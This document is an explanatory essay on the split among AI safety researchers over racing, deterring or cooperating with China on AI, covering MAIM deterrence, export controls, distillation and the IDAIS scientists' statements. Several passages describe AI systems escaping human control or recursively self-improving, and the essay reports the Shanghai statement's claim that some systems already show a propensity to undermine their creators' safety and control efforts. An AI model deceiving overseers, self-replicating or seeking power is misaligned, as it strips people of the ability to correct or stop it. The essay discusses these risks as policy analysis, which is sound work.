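# The split among AI safety researchers over racing China or cooperating with it on AI

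## What the researchers agree on and where they divide

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and AI safety researchers disagree about how the United States should deal with China. Some want a secure American lead, some want the two countries to deter each other from rushing to build the most powerful systems, and others want agreed limits and shared safety work. This debate has run since about 2023, mostly among people who already accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic. It is separate from the older debate over whether such fears are exaggerated.

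Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio give conflicting advice, but their views of the danger from AI are much the same. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024), the best-known case for an American lead. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes deterrence. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argues for international cooperation. Aschenbrenner calls the control of AI systems much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem" and says that "failure could easily be catastrophic". In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) quotes both lines against Aschenbrenner's conclusion and counts Bengio among the leading researchers who deeply doubt that anyone can reliably control such systems. Bengio also signed a one-sentence statement, published by Hendrycks's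 center in 2023, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as the most competent humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all of these tasks. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a technological and military lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. AGI might provide such a lead because it could do most human labor, including scientific research, and so speed up both economic growth and weapons development. If AI also sped up AI research, even a short lead might widen quickly.

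Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A government that mainly fears the rival has a reason to hurry, while one that mainly fears loss of control has a reason to slow down, since it gains nothing by being the first to build a system it cannot control.

### Racing, deterrence, cooperation and division

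*Racing* means choosing AI policy mainly to reach AGI or superintelligence before a rival does. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a similar definition and conclude from it that a racing country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors' developers. They say racing makes sense only to someone who believes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, that the nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that another country is already racing or likely to start.

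Given those beliefs, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with payoffs of 4 for a country that races alone, 0 for the one that holds back, 3 each if both hold back, and 2 each if both race. Only the order of these numbers matters, and opponents of racing dispute it. If a race carries a large enough risk of loss of control, even the "winner" may do worse than under mutual restraint.

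Fierce commercial competition is not necessarily a race in this sense. According to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), American companies are pushing the frontier with advanced chips and vast data centers, while China is pursuing wide adoption of cheaper, open models. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way, though they noted that the rhetoric had moved in that direction.

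*Deterrence* means discouraging a rival from an action by threatening a response that would make the action fail or leave the rival worse off. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on each power's ability to sabotage a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. Deterrence does not require racing, because a country with no superintelligence project of its own could still prepare cyberattacks against a rival's.

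*Cooperation on safety* ranges from joint research to a treaty with inspections. Two countries can compete for customers and still warn each other when an AI system causes a dangerous incident. The United States and China did something similar in November 2023, when American restrictions on chip sales to China were already in force. Brakel recounts that officials from both countries shared a stage at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and that two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open a channel for talks on AI.

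*Bloc division* is the separation of US-led and Chinese AI into two systems with their own chips, models, rules and research communities. Institutions are forming on both sides. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Neither body exists to build superintelligence. Two blocs could, in principle, trade little and share no standards while both kept their AI well short of superintelligence. Competition to build the most capable models can also happen without bloc division, as it does between OpenAI and Anthropic, which operate in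 one country under the same laws.

A single policy can therefore serve several strategies. A government might restrict chip sales to win a race, or to gain a large enough lead that it could slow down without falling behind. The restrictions deepen the division between blocs whatever their purpose.

### A range of positions

The positions form a range, and many people hold a mixture. Aschenbrenner is near the end that favors racing, as is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and argues that regulation would help China overtake the United States.

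Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is harder to place. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown of AI development on safety grounds. He asked the United States to keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress, but also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The two positions may be compatible as policy, but as ABC News reported, China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

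Hendrycks's deterrence proposal falls between the case for a lead and the case for agreed limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation but allow for "carefully crafted deterrence measures". Brakel, writing as policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, argues that cooperation serves the American national interest better than confrontation. Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023 to agree on joint statements about extreme AI risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization, works on AI safety in China and on exchange with researchers abroad.

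Chinese opinion also varies. Brakel contrasts Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned that reckless AI development can threaten humanity, with Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI program and whom *The Economist* identified as a leading voice against restraint.

### The two countries in late 2026

American AI models are ahead of Chinese ones, and how urgent the dispute seems depends partly on the size of that lead. Estimates of it vary with the skill tested and who is judging. In July 2026 much of the argument was about Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. It is "open-weight", meaning that others can download the trained model and run it themselves. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation.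 One benchmark measured whether a model could turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

Four days earlier, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

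The two assessments are compatible, because a model can be nearly as good as other models in general use and still be much worse at hacking. Hacking is also only one of the abilities that matter to the debate.

The gap in computing power is easier to measure. Training and running AI models requires large numbers of specialized chips, and analysts express capacity in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings in satellite images, then used the units' type, size and number to estimate how much computing equipment the buildings could support. They inferred which chips were inside from estimates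 of Huawei's chip sales.

They estimated Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the interval puts Horinger at 3% to 12% of its capacity, so Horinger is much smaller even at the high end. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data entry updated on November 6, 2026, projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

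Comparing single sites, however, exaggerates the national difference. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. The US share is thus five times China's, while Colossus 2 is about fourteen times the size of Horinger.

Chip production explains much of the shortfall. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte to rise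 from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period, so more memory alone would not let Huawei catch up.

American *export controls*, the rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, are a large part of the reason. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power from data centers elsewhere, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) explains. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against such arrangements. The bureau's announcement, BIS (2026), gives the aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. (It calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips, which is a label for advanced AI chips and has nothing to do with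 whether superintelligence exists.)

The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

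Chip controls do not stop Chinese developers from learning from American models. In *distillation*, a powerful "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and developers use its output to train another, usually smaller, "student" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a small example from 2024, found in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is attractive because developers can reuse one expensive answer many times. However, it cannot copy everything a leading model can do, and the student's developers still need computing power.

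Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from American models. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected that these companies had made it the core of their development strategy, had used proxy services to evade regional blocks and safeguards, and had probably done so with the Chinese government's knowledge.

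The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", although Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The error does not refute the wider accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates.

Chinese officials had already defended themselves in July, when they met Commerce Department officials in Chengdu. According to an American official cited by AsiaOne, they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. In the same article, an official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A count of extracted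 tokens cannot settle how much distillation matters, because it does not measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them.

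## The case for an American lead and the case for deterrence

The United States leads in AI, but people who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about what it should do with that lead. Aschenbrenner wants to protect the lead and use part of it for safety work. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that trying to turn it into dominance would provoke an attack.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner makes his case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which he published in June 2024. The case has four premises:

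1. Superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.
2. China can still compete, by building more computing power and stealing American algorithms.
3. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent at home and impose its will abroad.
4. A comfortable lead would give democracies time to make superintelligence safe, and a narrow one would not.

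Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and similar technology. He thinks billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive. He argues that it could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through.

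Aschenbrenner expected that 7-nanometer chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100, would be good enough for China, and that power would limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thought better American algorithms might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that China could easily steal them because a researcher could explain the key ideas in an hour-long call.

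Aschenbrenner's forecast about chips looks weak so far. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, partly because it lacks fast memory, a problem he mentioned in a footnote. But he was looking a few years ahead, and the success of distillation suggests he was right to expect American advances to leak.

Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a coup, and he fears that robots that always obeyed would remove that check on dictatorship. He prefers democracies more because they can find and fix their mistakes than because their values are correct. But obedient robot armies would also be dangerous in the hands of an American president or the head of an AI company, so the danger is as much a reason to limit whoever gets superintelligence first as it is to want an American victory.

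The fourth premise is that a longer lead would leave more room for safety. With a two-month lead, Aschenbrenner writes, the United States would have no margin for caution and would rush to build systems much smarter than people. With two years, it could pause for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to research on controlling AI.

He has little hope for a safety treaty while the race is close, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were more stable, he argues, because they left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither could win by cheating. He would instead offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China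 would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation. He cites as precedent the bargain in which countries accepted a nonproliferation regime in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology.

China would have to rely on that promise just when the United States no longer had to keep it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it hard to imagine how a commitment made before the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage could bind it afterward. He raises the option of writing into the AI's specification that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule, but he doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

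Amodei once held a similar view. *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races* recounts that his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed combining "robust military superiority" with an offer to distribute the benefits of powerful AI. His 2026 call for a slowdown departs from that position, but his support for chip restrictions suggests that he still wants democracies to lead.

### Would a lead be decisive?

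A country has a *secure second strike* if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to take this ability away from a well-prepared country. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time, with no chance to test the whole plan in the real world. Small failure rates would add up. For example, if 1,000 independent steps all had to work and each was 99.9% reliable, the plan would succeed only about 37% of the time.

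The defender can also make the attack harder. Fearon suggests decoys, command systems disconnected from outside networks, and missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if American missile defenses were perfect, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion, and that the far larger American arsenal has not forced it to give up its weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War is a poor guide to a war with China.

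Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment similarly conclude in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that even a massive lead in AGI would not let a country fully impose its will on a rival that could still retaliate.

But countermeasures take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that weapons used to improve slowly enough for rivals to protect their nuclear forces, while automated military research might put one country years or decades ahead before the other could respond. Fearon's partial answer is that the attacker faces delays too. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is no use until the attacker has built the factories and worked out how to use the swarm in battle.

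So the dispute is largely about whether the leader could deploy new weapons faster than its rival could hide its existing ones and build more. The rival's task looks easier, at least at first, and a government planning a first strike would need to be almost certain of success. Fearon's argument is therefore persuasive against the claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive, but less so if the lead is several years and the leader has automated factories.

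Fearon also accepts that AI could help a country seize disputed territory and might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He says he has no considered view on AI systems with goals of their own. If he is right, coming second would be less disastrous than Aschenbrenner fears, but loss of control would be just as dangerous.

A lead might also be too short to matter. Delaney argues that if China could keep stealing trained models, it might follow so closely that the United States never gained a large advantage. Aschenbrenner agrees that this would happen under the security he saw in 2024, and his plan depends on securing the laboratories. China would still be at a disadvantage with stolen models, because it would have fewer chips to run them on. But as long as theft is easy, China also gets much of what the United States gains by hurrying.

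### Spending the lead on safety

Even a two-year lead would only make a delay possible. The people in charge would also have to believe the lead was real and be willing to give up some of it.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024, cites two examples from American history as reasons for doubt. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's attempt to build a bomb had failed, and during the Cold War American officials worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Today's AI lead is hard to measure, so a government could easily make the same mistake.

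American companies are also racing each other. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Miles Brundage argues that commercial rivalry already pushes developers to cut corners on safety and security. A two-year lead over China would not reduce the competitive pressure OpenAI faces from Anthropic. Aschenbrenner's solution is a government-led effort he calls "the Project". This might end the commercial race, but it would also let the national security establishment decide whether to slow down. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that concerns about survival and supremacy would dominate there even with a lead.

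The United States would be more likely to use its lead to improve safety if the government decided in advance what would make it stop development, such as a failed test of whether people could control the system, and gave the power to stop to someone who wasn't responsible for winning the race. Aschenbrenner's chapter does not propose such an arrangement.

*Against Aschenbrenner* also accuses him of helping to create the race he describes. It draws on securitization theory, which holds that something becomes a security issue when people with authority persuade others that it threatens their survival, making extraordinary measures acceptable. In 2023, the political scientist Nathan Sears applied this theory to dangers facing all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that the great powers tended to fail to address these dangers when they put national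 survival first. The paper argues that if Washington decides it needs AGI supremacy to survive, it will race even without a real competitor, and states will no longer trust each other enough to work together.

As evidence, the essay counts 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and 6 of "humanity". The counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasized but not whether he influenced anyone. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for its Manhattan-style program later in 2024, though the timing alone does not show that he prompted the call.

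Aschenbrenner's own chapter contains the best reply to the claim that he alerted Beijing. He expects China's leaders to notice AGI anyway, as AI starts to automate software engineering and companies build trillion-dollar computing clusters. One essay would add little to signals that large. But once governments are alert, they could treat AI as a weapon to acquire before their rivals or as a shared danger, and influential essays can affect which they choose.

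*Against Aschenbrenner* also identifies a problem in his argument. If China's leaders understand that superintelligence could defeat their nuclear deterrent, they have a reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. If they do not, much of the case for racing them disappears. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in a footnote that there would be "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters".

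### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They accept that sole control of superintelligence could bring dominance, but for that reason they oppose an American crash project to build it. They argue that such a project depends on China tolerating permanent inferiority, or the risk that the Americans would lose control of the AI. The United States could not hide the huge data centers it would need, so a project meant to make the country safe could provoke an attack.

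MAIM begins with each power watching the other's leading AI projects, largely through espionage. The main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and build their successors. Using AI only to help human researchers work faster does not count. A rival would fear a recursion because it might quickly give one country an insurmountable lead, or because the developers might lose control of the result, which would endanger everyone.

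A country that expected a rival's AI to begin recursively improving itself would try to disrupt the project. It could start with covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centers. If both countries expect this response, neither has much reason to try for sole control.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction. But while nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, under MAIM a country threatens to sabotage an AI project before it can succeed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

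Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage already exists, and they propose ways to make it less dangerous. Governments would discuss which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, so that a minor cyberattack would serve as a warning. They would build data centers far from cities, but would avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing to rush to superintelligence. They would also develop inspections that could distinguish a dangerous project from a data center running consumer chatbots.

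The nonproliferation part of the strategy aims to keep advanced chips, trained models and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The competitiveness part calls for more domestic chip manufacturing, military use of AI and drones, and legal rules for AI agents.

These goals conflict. Aschenbrenner wants to secure American laboratories as fast as possible, while Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM might want to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what the laboratories were doing and would have an alternative to missile strikes. But it is hard to leave a laboratory open to Chinese intelligence while keeping everyone else out.

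### Objections and replies

The first difficulty is detecting a recursion in time, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary for AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm might matter more and be much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Research also takes place in many laboratories at once, and spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its secrets.

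Arnold worries that American analysts might misread China's stockpiling of chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, leading the United States to attack by mistake, or that they might miss a real breakthrough. Fear of being attacked first could make both sides quicker to strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say there would be time to act, since most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also say deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is.

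The comparison is imperfect. An attacker knows when it is shutting down a power grid, but AI developers could automate their research gradually, and Delaney points out that there might never be an obvious moment to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create this uncertainty, but preparing to bomb data centers gives a country more ways to start a war over a false alarm.

Sabotage may also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Trying has a higher expected value than stopping if the probability that the project survives sabotage, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost of the attempt. If leaders believe that success would bring world dominance, even a small probability may tempt them, unless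 sabotage adds a further penalty or they take the risk of losing control seriously. Developers might also raise that probability by moving underground or spreading training across many sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that data centers are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. They add that MAIM can be useful even when it does not stop a project. Threats aimed at recursion could push developers toward less risky methods, and a country that hardened its data centers and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it is more modest than the claim that neither side would make a bid for superintelligence.

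The most serious objection is that strikes could escalate into nuclear war. Delaney writes that China might hesitate to attack American soil for this reason. He adds that Washington might see an attack as broader than China intended, because AI data centers are so important to the economy and the military. Physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are also far outside current international norms.

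Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the aggressor is the country seeking total dominance, and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defense. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think some escalation is unavoidable if countries race without cooperating, and that an escalation ladder that starts with small steps gives them time to negotiate. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so that case offers little reassurance about strikes between the United States and China.

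MAIM also depends on the belief that superintelligence would be decisive. If Fearon is right, China could rely on its nuclear weapons and would have less reason to attack. But leaders could still start a war because they mistakenly believed superintelligence would be decisive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, emphasizes that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do.

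Delaney has roughly estimated the probability of each step in this sequence. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance of sabotage after which the United States backs down, and about a 17% chance of sabotage after which it does not. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can find MAIM's prediction plausible and still be frightened by the policy.

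By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were presenting deterrence as a temporary measure to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until countries could move to a more verifiable arrangement. They had also grown more hopeful about inspections, citing "early yet promising" work since the original paper. But they still expected governments to accept inspections only once the threat of sabotage gave them a strong reason to.

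## The case for US-China cooperation on safety

Researchers who favor cooperation think the United States and China can work together on AI safety without first threatening each other's data centers. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger both countries, so each has reason to want the other's systems to be safe. Scientists from both countries have developed this argument at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, Yao, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting in October 2023.

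### The scientists' statements

At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, the IDAIS participants proposed *red lines*, meaning behaviors or capabilities that AI systems should never have:

- Replication and improvement: no system should copy or improve itself, or build another of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help.
- Power-seeking: no system should act to unduly increase its own power and influence.
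- Weapons: no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

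The rule on self-improvement largely overlaps with the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks wants to deter, but it would let AI build its successors if people approved and took part. The rule on deception supports the rest, since testers cannot enforce the other rules if a system can fool them. But words like "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot of room for disagreement. The rule on cyberattacks may also be hard to uphold, since the top American models can already write many working attacks.

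Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement alongside Bengio, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signed it.

The Venice statement of September 2024 focused more on institutions. Its signatories called AI safety a "global public good", something that benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it. They proposed that national safety authorities prepare for emergencies together, for example by registering models, reporting incidents and agreeing in advance which warning signs required a response. Developers would have to show that a powerful model was safe before releasing it, and keep monitoring it afterward. Governments and philanthropists would fund independent research on safety and verification, including ways for states to check each other's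 claims. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, signed the statement.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists turned to *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They wrote that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring, and called for an international body to coordinate standards for red lines that outsiders could verify. They also wanted more research on building safety into systems from the start.

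Hendrycks signed the Shanghai statement four months after he published his deterrence strategy, so he evidently saw no contradiction between the two. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, also signed. American security agencies later accused StepFun and other companies of distilling American models.

The fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, focused on misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarizes its warning that within a year, attackers with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. The signatories asked states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on leading models and coordinate prevention. Misuse may be an easier place for the two governments to start than loss of control, because neither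 has to accept a disputed theory about future AI to worry about criminals attacking its power grid. Each also depends on the other's precautions, since American safeguards do little good if an attacker can download an equally capable Chinese model that has none.

None of these statements binds a government or a company. Most of the signatories are academics, though a few work close to the state, including Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The scientists presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials, and IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. The statements are good evidence that leading experts in both countries can agree on the dangers, but much weaker evidence that either government would give anything up to address them.

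### What China does about safety

Many Americans who favor racing doubt that China would do its share. Concordia AI tracks safety work there in a series of reports, *State of AI Safety in China*. The 2025 edition found that the number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI had more than doubled in a year. A count of papers does not show how good the research is, or whether companies use it when they train and release models. Concordia promotes the international exchange that its findings support, and its founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.

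In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Carnegie Endowment researcher Sheehan describes China's system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models, backed by technical standards that experts from companies, universities and government write together. The early rules mostly controlled the content AI could generate and spread online. Regulators have since added rules on labeling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots, and are developing safeguards for AI agents. Sheehan calls these the world's most extensive AI regulations and says they did not dramatically slow innovation.

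The registration system shows that Beijing has the means to enforce safety rules, which helps answer the claim that China would never restrain its own companies. But a government that is strict about political speech can still be lax about the risk of losing control of AI, and Sheehan notes that technical research on frontier AI safety is newer in China than in the United States. It is unknown how far Beijing would use its enforcement powers against a dangerous but valuable model.

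### Bengio's answer to the fear of losing

Bengio has signed all five IDAIS statements, and the two most recent contain his answer to the claim that slowing down would let China win. The Shanghai statement treats control of advanced AI as an unsolved problem for every developer. If that is right, a country that wins by skipping safety work may end up with a system it cannot control. The London statement adds that attackers may not belong to any government, a danger neither country can escape by being ahead.

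The Shanghai signatories wanted the same red lines to apply in every country, with compliance verifiable so that no country would have to rely on a rival's word. The statements do not ask the United States to stop while China continues.

This answer is strong if loss of control is likely. Someone who puts that risk at 1% and thinks a Chinese victory would be a disaster could accept everything Bengio says about unsolved problems and still prefer to race. The answer also supports mutual limits, but is less useful for deciding what the United States should do if China refuses them. Some precautions would still be worth taking alone, since an American accident would hurt Americans whether or not China had been careful.

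### Degrees of cooperation

The least demanding form of cooperation is an incident channel, a way for one government to warn the other quickly about a dangerous event. If a Chinese model began copying itself onto foreign servers, a warning could help American companies contain it and reassure American officials that China was not attacking. Neither country has to slow its AI development or reveal how its models work.

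Sheehan argues for somewhat more, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would improve safety for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would share useful information. Officials could do this in formal talks, while researchers discussed less sensitive subjects in unofficial "Track II" meetings. He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and would treat them as a bonus.

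Sheehan thinks testing methods would be among the most valuable things to exchange. Examples include tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. But instructions for testing a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he argues, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. When a technical exchange looks too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

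*Verified limits* go much further. The two countries would agree not to build certain systems or train models above a certain size, and would let each other check compliance. At this point cooperation starts to constrain a race, and cheating could bring a large advantage.

A joint laboratory would go further, with both countries developing the most advanced AI in one place and sharing the results. It would remove the reason to race if it were the only such project. But each government would have to give its rival access to its best technology and be sure that the other had no secret project at home. Losing control of an AI in the shared laboratory could also affect everyone at once.

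People who say cooperation with China is impossible often mean the last two forms of cooperation, while supporters often point to the success of the first two. An incident channel can work between countries that are racing, but its success would not show whether those countries could agree to stop.

### Can a pact work without trust?

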